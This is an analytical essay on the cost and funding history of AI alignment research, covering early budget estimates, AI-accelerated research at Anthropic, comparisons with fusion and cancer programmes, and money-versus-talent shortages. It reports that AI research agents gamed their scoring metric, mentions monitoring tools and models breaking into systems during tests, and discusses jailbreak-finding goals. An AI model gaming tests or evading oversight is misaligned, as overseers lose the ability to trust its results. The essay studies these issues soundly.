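In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks, which seems right because people still supervised the work and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. If the work Claude led was as useful as the rest and took no staff time, every 100 researchers were producing what 135 would have produced without Claude.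 The gain was smaller if people spent hours checking that work, or if Claude took on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

An outside assessment also found a large effect. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic develops its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The assessment is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

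Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in its S-1 that it might meet this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already met it, based on METR's findings.

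All of this concerns AI development in general, of which alignment is a small part. If AI doubles the speed of capability research but speeds up alignment research by less, each alignment researcher works faster but has less time to finish.

### Alignment research at $22 an hour

The best evidence on alignment itself comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in the spring of 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Jan Leike, one of the researchers, had led OpenAI's Superalignment team when it worked on the same problem in 2023.

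They used two small open models. The weak model picked the better answer in pairs of chatbot answers, making many mistakes, and the strong model had to learn from those labels. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours. The agents did better when each started with a different research direction. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

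Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost of running the agents and training the models at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, a 2,000-hour working year costs about $45,000, less than a quarter of the $200,000 assumed here for a human researcher-year. $140 million would buy as many agent-hours as the hours people have worked on technical AI safety since 2000.

Those hours would not be equivalent. The $18,000 does not include the time people spent choosing the problem, building the tests and writing the tools that the agents started with. The human score came from a week of tuning known methods, whereas the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. That score is therefore weak evidence of what a human team could have done with a similar effort.

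The results also transferred unevenly. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 454* that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They had tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements, and suspected that they had implemented the idea badly.

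The agents also cheated. On the math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. On the coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be correct. The researchers could suppress such cheating by limiting how often the agents checked their scores, but only when the limit was around ten checks in hundreds of hours of work.

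The agents could make progress because every idea got a score within hours. Much of alignment research has no such score, and if it did, someone would need to check that the score measured what it was supposed to, because these agents are so good at finding loopholes. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from generating and testing ideas to designing the tests. Choosing among research directions is harder to automate, though AI is improving at it too. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude had to pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it succeeded 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

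Suppose well-specified problems take up 40 percent of an alignment researcher's time, and agents take over all of them without needing supervision. The researcher can then do the other 60 percent of the job about 1.7 times as fast, no matter how many thousands of agent-hours the company buys. A forecaster who added those hours to the researcher-years would greatly overestimate how much the work had sped up.

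## How far off the estimates were, and why

Few of the estimates made since 2000 can be shown to be too low, because hardly anyone has spent money on the work they described. The table gives sums in 2026 prices, which are about 1.9 times those of 2000 and 1.5 times those of 2011.

| Date | Estimate | In 2026 prices | What has happened since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | A couple of dozen people, with unlimited time | No sum given | MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 | Untested |
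| January 2000 | $100 million to $1 billion, for a chance of finishing by 2010 | $190 million to $1.9 billion | The institute spent at most $5.5 million by the end of 2010 | Untested |
| September 2000 | Less than a large company's Y2K repairs (tens to hundreds of millions) | About twice as much | The same | Untested |
| January 2001 | Yudkowsky and a cluster of ordinary computers | No sum given | He could have had both, and dropped the design | Too low |
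| February 2011 | Several million dollars a year, given the right team and groundwork | $4.4 million a year, if "several" means three | MIRI's budget was $1.75 million in 2016 | Untested |
| 2015 | Possibly 20 mathematician-philosophers for 20 years | $80 million at $200,000 each per year | About 3,100 technical researcher-years, mostly on other approaches | Untested |
| Summer 2015 | MIRI's fundraising targets, $250,000 to $6 million | $350,000 to $8.4 million | MIRI never offered these as the cost of a solution | Not comparable |
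| Autumn 2022 | A prize costing $10 million to $2 billion | $11 million to $2.3 billion | The sum is the cost of a contest | Not comparable |
| March 2023 | At least 30 years | No sum given | Less than four years have passed | Untested |
| July 2023 | Four years and 20 percent of OpenAI's compute | Undisclosed | The team got far less and closed after ten months | Untested |
| October 2023 | A third of AI research budgets | Varies with the budget | Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026 | Not comparable |
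| 2025 | At least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of Jones's scenarios | More than $310 billion a year | $3 billion to $6 billion worldwide in 2026 | Not comparable |

The January 2001 estimate comes closest to a failed forecast. It required one man and some ordinary computers, which the institute could probably have afforded. He gave up the approach himself, which counts against the estimate more than a lack of money would have, though it could still be called untested because he moved on to other work.

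Yudkowsky's 2000 estimate of the annual cost per developer has held up well. He budgeted $50,000, with everything included. The four salaries that Karnofsky recorded in 2011 averaged $56,500, or about $43,000 in 2000 prices, before overheads. Yudkowsky could look up what a year of someone's work cost, but he had no similar source for how many years the job would take.

### When spending passed the tiers of the 2000 plan

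The 2000 plan had tiers at up to $1 million, $10 million, and $100 million to $1 billion. The next table shows when donors' total spending on AI safety passed each level. The dates are based on the assumptions that each grant was spent over two years and that grants rose steadily between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | Passed, in dollars of the day | Passed, in 2000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Between 2002 and 2009 | Between 2002 and 2010 |
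| $10 million | Between 2013 and 2016 | Between 2014 and 2017 |
| $100 million | 2020 or 2021 | 2021 or 2022 |
| $1 billion | 2026 on the high estimate, not yet on the low one | Not yet |

If the AI companies' own safety spending counts too, the total passed $1 billion by 2026 even in 2000 dollars.

This arguably refutes the plan. Yudkowsky wrote that with $100 million to $1 billion the institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He also thought that the ideas he already had were enough, without any further genius. If he had been right about how hard the problem was, a field with several times the minimum sum and thousands of researcher-years would probably have solved it, even if nobody followed his approach.

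The counterargument is that nobody funded the project he described. The money paid for policy work, training programmes and tests of other people's models, but not for Elisson, the AI that the plan was meant to produce. Spending on other things, even if it exceeds his estimate, does not show that the estimate was too low. The plan also relied on an industry that would do much of the work at its own expense, so it is hard to use the industry's costs as evidence against the estimate, although Anthropic's operating costs for the first half of 2026 alone were about nine times the top of the highest tier in today's prices.

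On balance, the accounts leave the top tier untested. But the plan's author soon called much of it obsolete, and the institute dropped Flare, the project it was supposed to start with. If the plan went unfunded because the people who knew it best stopped believing in it, and not just because of bad luck with donors, that is also evidence against its budget.

### Optimism about one's own plan

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for the habit of forecasting a project from the details of its plan while ignoring how similar projects turned out. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students took an average of 55 days to finish their theses. They had predicted an average of 34 days, and 49 in the worst case.

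Yudkowsky took some precautions against this. He gave a minimum, a best guess and a maximum for his starting costs. He also wanted a plan that needed only about half of people's maximum effort, so that they could save extraordinary efforts for unexpected problems.

His reasoning about earlier projects, however, is close to a textbook case of the fallacy. By 2000, AI researchers had been missing their own forecasts for four decades. Yudkowsky set that record aside because he thought only one of their programs, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, had been a real attempt at a whole mind. Eurisko had done "pretty well", so he found it comforting that there was "no long history of failure to contend with". Almost any project can look promising if its planner can exclude past failures as a different kind of project. He did expect to "look back on that in five years and laugh our heads off".

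People tend to be more optimistic about their own projects than about other people's, and Yudkowsky's forecasts fit that pattern. In 2000 he hoped his own project could finish within ten years. In 2023, writing mainly about other people's work, he thought the safety problem alone could take thirty years. But he had spent those 23 years studying the problem, so his estimate might have risen just as much without any bias.

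### A different problem

Another possibility is that the early estimates were for different work from what was later funded. When Karnofsky interviewed the institute in 2011, one of its main research questions was how to build a system that could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. At the end of 2016, MIRI was still the largest technical research group in the field. According to AI Impacts, MIRI's agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's models.

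The job in 2026 is to oversee many commercial systems that nobody designed line by line and that are replaced by new versions every few months. It includes testing before release, monitoring afterwards and investigating when something goes wrong. The early budgets did not include most of this work. Manifund lists a Coefficient Giving grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which is best known for work on AI control. The grant is more than three times AI Impacts' figure for the entire field from 2014 to 2017.

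This explains how the field could spend so much without testing the old estimates. The original job could still cost more than its planners thought, since nobody has built a self-improving AI with a provably constant goal, for $10 million or any other sum.

### Figures that fit the donor

The amounts requested have grown with the wealth of the people being asked. The 2000 plan was to raise $300,000 for the first three years, and MIRI's highest target in 2015 was $6 million. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited founders to start new AI safety organisations, with funding of $20 million to $200 million or more at the largest stage.

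Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the level of funding "also changes what we're trying to do", and that the institute might take on low-priority research because a foundation was willing to pay for it.

The estimates would also have risen if everyone had honestly concluded that the problem was harder. A sudden change in the available money, with no change in the problem, would help separate the two explanations. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 comes close. People discussed prizes and fees of $1 billion when FTX's money seemed available, and the best-known statements of the following year gave years or percentages instead. But ChatGPT came out the same month FTX collapsed and changed what people were talking about, which weakens the comparison.

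There is also evidence against this explanation, such as the institute's admission in 2011 that it had no immediate plans for more funding.

### No agreed finish

Almost none of the estimates came with a test that would show when the work was done. OpenAI's 2023 announcement is the main exception.

Without a test of success, no one can measure how far off an estimate was, and the target can change without anyone saying so. The lack of a test doesn't by itself make estimates too low, because a forecaster with no definition of success could just as easily imagine a harder target than necessary.

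The record lets us distinguish some of these explanations. Budgets and research agendas show directly that the problem changed, and the institute's own documents show that it fitted its requests to its funding. We can't infer from either finding whether the original estimates of the cost to solve the problem were honest or accurate. Showing that the planning fallacy contributed would require a project that kept its goal, received its money and then overran, and the field has no large example. Bias is also hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, since an honest forecaster's median estimate should rise as money runs out without success.

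### Fusion had a price and a finish line

Other research programmes can help here, because some of them did define success. In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published a plan to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) aimed at a specific machine, a demonstration reactor from which companies could readily develop commercial ones. It offered the government five speeds, with costs from 1978 until the reactor started:

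| Path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Constant level of research | Perhaps never | None given |
| Moderate expansion | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | Late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Moderate expansion would have cost about $4 billion less than maximum effort, but slightly more than the two paths in between, because the laboratories would have to stay open longer. ERDA also said that others would decide the programme's funding, and that the funding would largely determine the date.

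Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980, but according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, nobody implemented the Act's provisions. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists what the government actually provided. For 1988, the aggressive path called for $879 million in 1978 dollars. Congress appropriated $335 million, worth about $190 million in 1978 dollars. From 1978 to 2000, the programme received about $11.6 billion in 2000 dollars, less than a third of ERDA's estimate, which was roughly $37 billion in the same dollars.

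So the 1976 estimate is untested too, at least for the United States. The estimate looks worse if we count other countries' spending. ERDA put the American share of the world's fusion effort at about a third. If that share had held, the world would have spent about $35 billion by 2000 without building a demonstration reactor. Rowberg reports that by then the programmes abroad, mainly in Japan and Europe, were much larger than the American one, so the true figure was probably higher. But countries that each build their own experiments duplicate some of the work.

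In *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (1990), the heads of five American fusion centres put the whole cost at $29 billion in 1990 dollars, of which $11 billion was already spent. They aimed for a demonstration reactor in 2020, which was 30 years away, compared with 22 years on the aggressive path in 1976. The new plan needed about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s, and in 1996 Congress provided about a third of that.

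Fusion had a fixed goal, a defined finish and a detailed budget, and its dates still slipped by decades, so a lack of defined success can't be the whole reason research forecasts go wrong. The fusion planners were much clearer than the people who made the alignment estimates about what their forecasts depended on. They published in advance what they expected at each level of funding, including the level at which the project might never finish, so an outsider can see which condition failed.

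### A summer, a war and a sequence

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, is often cited as the worst forecast in the field's history. John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, about $165,000 in today's money, to fund ten people for two months, or less than two researcher-years. The problems they planned to work on included language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves.

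The 1955 Dartmouth proposal predicted that ten people could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems in a summer, which is too vague to score. It did not say they could solve them all. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. The proposal was a funding request, but later readers treated it as an estimate of what solving the problems would cost, as people still do with MIRI's fundraisers.

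The American "war on cancer" is a better example of optimism. The National Cancer Act of 1971 authorised about $1.6 billion over three years, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. By 2009 the National Cancer Institute had spent more than $100 billion. The age-adjusted death rate kept rising until 1991, then fell by about a third over the next three decades, partly because people smoked less. Cancer turned out to be many diseases, and doctors can now cure some of them but barely treat others. The campaigners' forecast was badly wrong, but few people would say the money was wasted.

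The Human Genome Project, by contrast, cost less than expected. In 1990 its planners expected to spend $3 billion over 15 years to read the human genetic sequence. They finished in 2003, two years early, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Laboratories could divide the genome among themselves and count the letters they had read, the cost of reading each letter fell quickly, and competition from a private company, Celera, sped up the work.

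A careful definition of success also helped the project. The 2003 sequence left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read, and researchers did not fill the gaps until 2022. The project could still declare success because it had agreed beforehand to leave those stretches out. The sequence is very useful even with 8 percent missing, but a powerful AI that pursues the wrong aim in 8 percent of situations might not be.

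### Forecasting from similar projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies large projects, developed reference-class forecasting, the standard remedy for the planning fallacy. A planner finds finished projects of the same kind, looks at how far they overran, and adjusts the new budget by that much. His work for the British government found that rail planners who would accept a one in five chance of an overrun should add 57 percent to their estimates.

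The right adjustment depends heavily on the class of project. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner give average overruns of 1 percent for solar power, 73 percent for information technology and 120 percent for nuclear power. Averages can also hide much larger overruns. About 18 percent of the technology projects overran by more than 50 percent, and their average overrun was 447 percent, which would bring a system budgeted at $10 million to about $55 million.

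None of these classes clearly fits alignment. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at the time someone decides to build, when engineers have a design. The alignment estimates were made before there was a design, and sometimes before there was a list of problems. His figures also require a final cost, which excludes programmes like fusion that haven't reached their goal. A class of only those research problems that people eventually solved would make research look cheaper than it is.

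It is safest to estimate the costs of two kinds of work separately. Monitoring a company's models and screening out misuse is mostly software engineering plus a recurring expense, and Flyvbjerg's figures for technology projects are a reasonable guide to the engineering costs. Research on getting a model's aims right is better compared with fusion and cancer research.

Of those two, cancer seems the closer match to alignment so far. Researchers have found many different ways for a model to go wrong, they can reduce some of them without understanding all of them, and the spending has no end point. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that the first serious failure would be the last would reject the comparison, because cancer researchers have always been able to learn from treatments that failed. On that view, alignment has no reference class, so the remedy isn't available.

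### Errors in the other direction

At least one project in the field finished earlier than forecast. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal by 1 January 2027 and warned that research progress is hard to predict. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after about 230 of the 316 days it had allowed.

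The goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which is misuse prevention rather than alignment. Anthropic also judged its own success. Still, forecasting was easier because the company had specified in advance what it would compare, had a technical path in mind and allowed less than a year. Most estimates of the cost of alignment had none of these advantages.

Funders have underestimated how much they would give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $14 million to $28 million in its main round this year and recommended $63 million. One part of the round, for which it had expected $2 million to $4 million, came to $31 million. In the summer Manifund expected about $20 million from the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking project, and by November the figure was $45 million. Since funders can be wrong by a factor of two or more about what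 they will give away in the same year, forecasts of what a research problem will cost over decades are unlikely to be precise.

### Three dollars a calculation

The largest error of this kind may be in the price of research labour. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 for $116, or $2.33 per problem.

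A researcher paid $200,000 a year costs about $800 a day, more than 300 times as much. The early alignment plans priced all their research by the salaries of the people doing it, and an estimate made that way for this sort of work would now be hundreds of times too high.

How much of this carries over to alignment depends on how much of alignment consists of such problems. Chandra and colleagues asked for problems with answers that were hard to guess but easy to check, and most of the problems apply a known technique to a new case. They point out that such calculations come late in research, after someone has proposed a theory, chosen a question and turned it into something that can be calculated. In their experience, agents are still poor at replacing an intractable problem with a simpler one that is just as interesting, and the new problems agents propose tend to focus on dull details.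 The researchers describe these as impressions, and other physicists may have had better results.

The contrast between physics and mathematics supports the same conclusion. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, but have made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A computer can check a proof line by line, whereas a physical theory also has to be true of the world. The contrast isn't conclusive evidence, because AI companies have put a lot of effort into mathematics in particular.

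The graders at first marked several of Astra's physics answers wrong, then found that Astra had been right and the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. The experts could check this by redoing the calculations. If a reviewer and a more capable model disagree about whether the model is safe, there may be no calculation to redo, and the model may have a stake in the answer.

The only problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Working out a model's aims from its behaviour is similar, since many different aims could produce the same behaviour. A single failure is weak evidence, though, especially as the solution involved some wordplay on the terms in the question.

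Anthropic's experiment with a weak teacher shows that some alignment problems have answers that a computer can score. But even if agents did all the work on such problems for free, the total cost of alignment would fall by a factor of ten only if that work had made up nine tenths of the cost.

### Interpretability lowers its sights

A recent change of plan at Anthropic is an example of a laboratory revising its forecast. For years its interpretability team mainly tried to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them down into components that a person could understand. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

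Part of the reason is that explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved hard. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and the team already uses tools that do this in monitors for Anthropic's own models, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The other reasons have more to do with urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes will miss more. Anthropic's models have also broken into real computer systems during tests, and the company needs to find out why. A team in that position might put off trying to fully understand neural networks even if its estimate of how long that would take hadn't changed.

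Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where solutions would be directly useful and the team could measure its progress. Two leading teams stopped making the same goal their main focus within about a year of each other, so it was probably harder than they had hoped, though they could also have influenced each other.

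Neither post gives a cost or a date for the original goal, so nobody can calculate how wrong the first expectation was. The closest figure is Lindsey's horizon, which suggests that the team doesn't expect full understanding to be useful within 18 months. If the goal remains shelved, it will never count as an overrun. The same is true of Flare, whose cost to completion is still unknown.

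## Whether money or talent was in short supply

Some of the early estimates are untested because nobody paid for the work, and others because the right people never appeared.

### What each shortage looks like

Benjamin Todd proposed a test for talent shortages in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). A field is short of a kind of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than the same salary in cash. Suppose a donor offers a laboratory either $200,000 or a good experimental researcher whose $200,000 salary the donor will pay. If the laboratory could use the cash to hire someone just as good, the two gifts are worth the same, and the laboratory only needs money. If it has advertised the role for a year and found nobody, the researcher is worth far more.

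Real cases are rarely this clear, because each sign of a shortage has other possible explanations.

| Sign | Shortage it suggests | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A funder runs out of money and rejects proposals it considers good | Money | The funder is fundraising and describes its rejects generously |
| An organisation struggles to meet its payroll | Money | Donors have lost faith in its work |
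| Grant money sits unspent | Talent | The grant covers several years |
| Posts stay empty for months | Talent | The employer pays too little or hires too cautiously |
| Pay rises quickly | Talent | Donors have become less careful with money |
| Hundreds of people apply for one post | Money, because there are too few posts | Few of the applicants could do the job |

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* lists an objection by Vipul Naik, who suggested that organisations short of talent might not be paying enough. Todd thought higher salaries wouldn't help much in AI safety, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested. Both could be right over different periods. Within a year, better pay mostly moves existing researchers between employers, but over ten years it can persuade students to enter the field.

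"Talent" also covers too many things. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, 80,000 Hours' 2018 correction to its own message, said that fields lack specific skills and are rarely short of talent in general. This is why a field can be short of both talent and money at once. Suppose a field has three senior researchers, each able to supervise five juniors, and forty juniors who want to work. Only fifteen can be supervised, and donating to the senior researchers' laboratories won't create another place. But some of the other 25 might do useful work alone if someone paid their rent, so for them the shortage is money.

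### The Manhattan Project argument

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter drafted in August 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined the Gates Foundation offering $100 million for the study of Friendly AI. He predicted that a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, but would have no real interest in the problem, since they had shown no curiosity before someone offered to pay. The result would be "a mess of false solutions". He feared that a Manhattan Project at such an early stage "would only increase the ratio of noise to signal".

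Yudkowsky's argument rests on how long people take to learn. The relevant knowledge was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary psychology, probability theory and several other fields, and no university taught it as one subject. He also cited a rule that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. By that rule, a scientist attracted by the money in 2006 would not have been ready until 2016.

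In 2006 Yudkowsky proposed multi-year grants for brilliant young scientists who had become interested in Friendly AI on their own, and thought this would take "considerably more funding than presently exists". He therefore saw a shortage of money for individuals as well as of people for a large programme. In 2000 he had thought that $100 million might be enough to reach the Singularity.

He worked for the Singularity Institute, which might have lost its leading position if a thousand professors had entered the field. But the institute also depended on donations, so it had little to gain by announcing that a very large donation would do harm.

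In 2022 Yudkowsky applied the same argument to a field of several hundred people. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise", because most researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and nobody in the field can reliably recognise real progress. But when Horgan asked him in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* what he would do about AI as king of the world, he proposed a Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers would be paid as much as at the top hedge funds and could share their work without publishing it. That suggests he was less concerned about the size of the budget than about who would receive it.

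It is hard to check whether later funding produced noise. Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have multiplied since 2019, and most come from people with no visible link to the safety organisations. Yudkowsky predicted roughly this influx, but someone would have to judge the papers to count the false solutions, and he doubts that the field's own judges can. His doubt applies least to problems that a computer can score, like Anthropic's experiment with a weak teacher, and few researchers had posed alignment problems in that form in 2006.

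### One grant round, two readings

In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million, and FLI offered about $6 million of it for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and 37 won grants. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because FLI would otherwise have had to reject several promising proposals.

Despite this apparent shortage of money, $1.186 million was enough to fund every proposal that the review panel rated among the strongest. Open Philanthropy had also found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than it had expected from FLI's estimate. That November, Todd cited the same grant as evidence that AI safety was short of talent, since about $1 million had covered the remaining high-quality proposals.

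The rules of the grant round make both readings less certain. FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly for that reason. A larger budget might therefore have attracted better proposals. Musk had also required FLI to spend his money evenly over three years, so FLI could not have spent it all if it funded any shorter projects. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, some money would have gone unspent even though good applicants still needed funding.

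Todd also pointed to two university centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, that had raised large grants for safety research and might not be able to fill all their posts. He knew of major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to support safety researchers but thought too few were good enough. Readers couldn't check this, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice, so it had an interest in the conclusion that people should change careers. He did report that some funders worried instead that nobody could make progress on the research at all.

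*EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a 2018 forum post, criticized the wider argument and found that the balance between talent and money varied greatly from one cause to another. Surveys in 2017 and 2018 had asked charities how much money they would want in exchange for losing a recent hire, and many named very large sums. 80,000 Hours later agreed that these surveys had misled many readers. In 2015, Todd had asked four biomedical research professors a similar question about an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was about £100,000 a year, and two were in the millions. But almost any field would look short of talent if the question were about its best people, just as an orchestra would pay a great deal for a star violinist even if it had to turn away dozens of competent ones.

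### Why Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI more

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead and published an unusually long explanation of its reasons.

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had them reviewed by eight outside academics and by its technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei). Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

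Most of the reviewers thought MIRI's work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper stood out as something few computer scientists could have done. The advisers thought an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years. They also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk, especially if very powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years. That doubt looks reasonable now that every leading model uses deep learning.

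Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI some money, partly because it might have been wrong about MIRI's work. Few people were qualified to judge that work, and MIRI had studied the problem for years when almost nobody else did. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about it longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also hoped the grant would attract more researchers to the field, and thought MIRI deserved some payment for its staff's time on the review.

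MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have enough time for discussion. Two of the reviewers, Amodei and Steinhardt, had argued with MIRI about its strategy in 2013, and so had Holden Karnofsky, who helped make the decision.

The grant is often seen as a case of a charity short of money, which is partly right. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had about $2.5 million in reserve. Its director, Nate Soares, said he would stop fundraising if he had $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, and that anything beyond that would go into prizes. But MIRI expected to be able to hire, and Open Philanthropy had the money but was not confident that the research would help. In 2017, after a very favourable outside review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", one of the five results,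 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

### The boom and the collapse of FTX

Funding grew quickly in 2021 and 2022. FTX launched its Future Fund in early 2022, and according to a news item from Binance (2022), a rival exchange, the fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and might eventually give up to $1 billion. According to a statement on the wiki page *Long-Term Future Fund*, apparently from 2022, what that small-grants fund could achieve was probably limited more by the number of good applications than by money or the managers' time.

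The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote in an open letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), that they were "devastated" that the fund would apparently be unable to honour many of its committed grants. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), some recipients never got the money FTX had promised, while others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to. A researcher who had received an FTX grant might therefore have been afraid to spend it.

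Money was a real limit, because losing one donor made a large difference to other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, 2023) reports that the fund made about 250 grants in 2022, worth about $10 million, or $40,000 each on average. In Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023), its managers reported spending about $1 million a month that spring. They had $992,870 left on 3 July, less than one month's grants, and wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. They had also become stricter, and calculated in a version of the report on the EA Forum that their new standard would have excluded 28 percent of their earlier 2022 grants.

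That November, *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, 2023) described promising applications that the fund had rejected for lack of money. Parikh made up the details to protect the applicants, but based each description on one to three real applications. A follow-up, *The grant decision boundary* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024), listed similar cases, including a six-month stipend for an independent safety researcher. The fund used both lists to appeal for donations, so it had a reason to choose attractive examples.

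Even allowing for that, the change is large. In about a year, the same fund went from being short of good applications to being short of money. People's abilities could hardly have changed that much so quickly, so the cause was mostly a change in available funding, though some applicants may have come to the fund because FTX could no longer pay them.

The research lost was probably less than 28 percent, because the managers were giving up the projects they rated lowest. McAleese's count of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. His method couldn't detect a bad year within that period, but the shortage didn't stop the field from growing.

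### What employers say they need

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, has published two surveys of employers. The first, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams and Carson Jones, 2024), summarised 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024. Organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money and had little need for managers. Once they reached around 20 staff, they strongly needed people who could manage staff and projects. Safety teams at the large AI companies had long lists of experiments to run and mostly wanted experienced people to run them. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager and had been hard to fill.

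Funders of independent researchers told MATS that there were plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals in a few established research directions and fewer speculative new ones.

One of the survey's contributors recalled that many employers wanted something like 50 extra iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. In MATS's terms, iterators run experiments, amplifiers manage and communicate, and connectors devise new research directions. Hiring that many people would also take a lot of money. At $200,000 each, the 61 or 62 hires would cost one employer more than $12 million a year, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave out in total in 2022.

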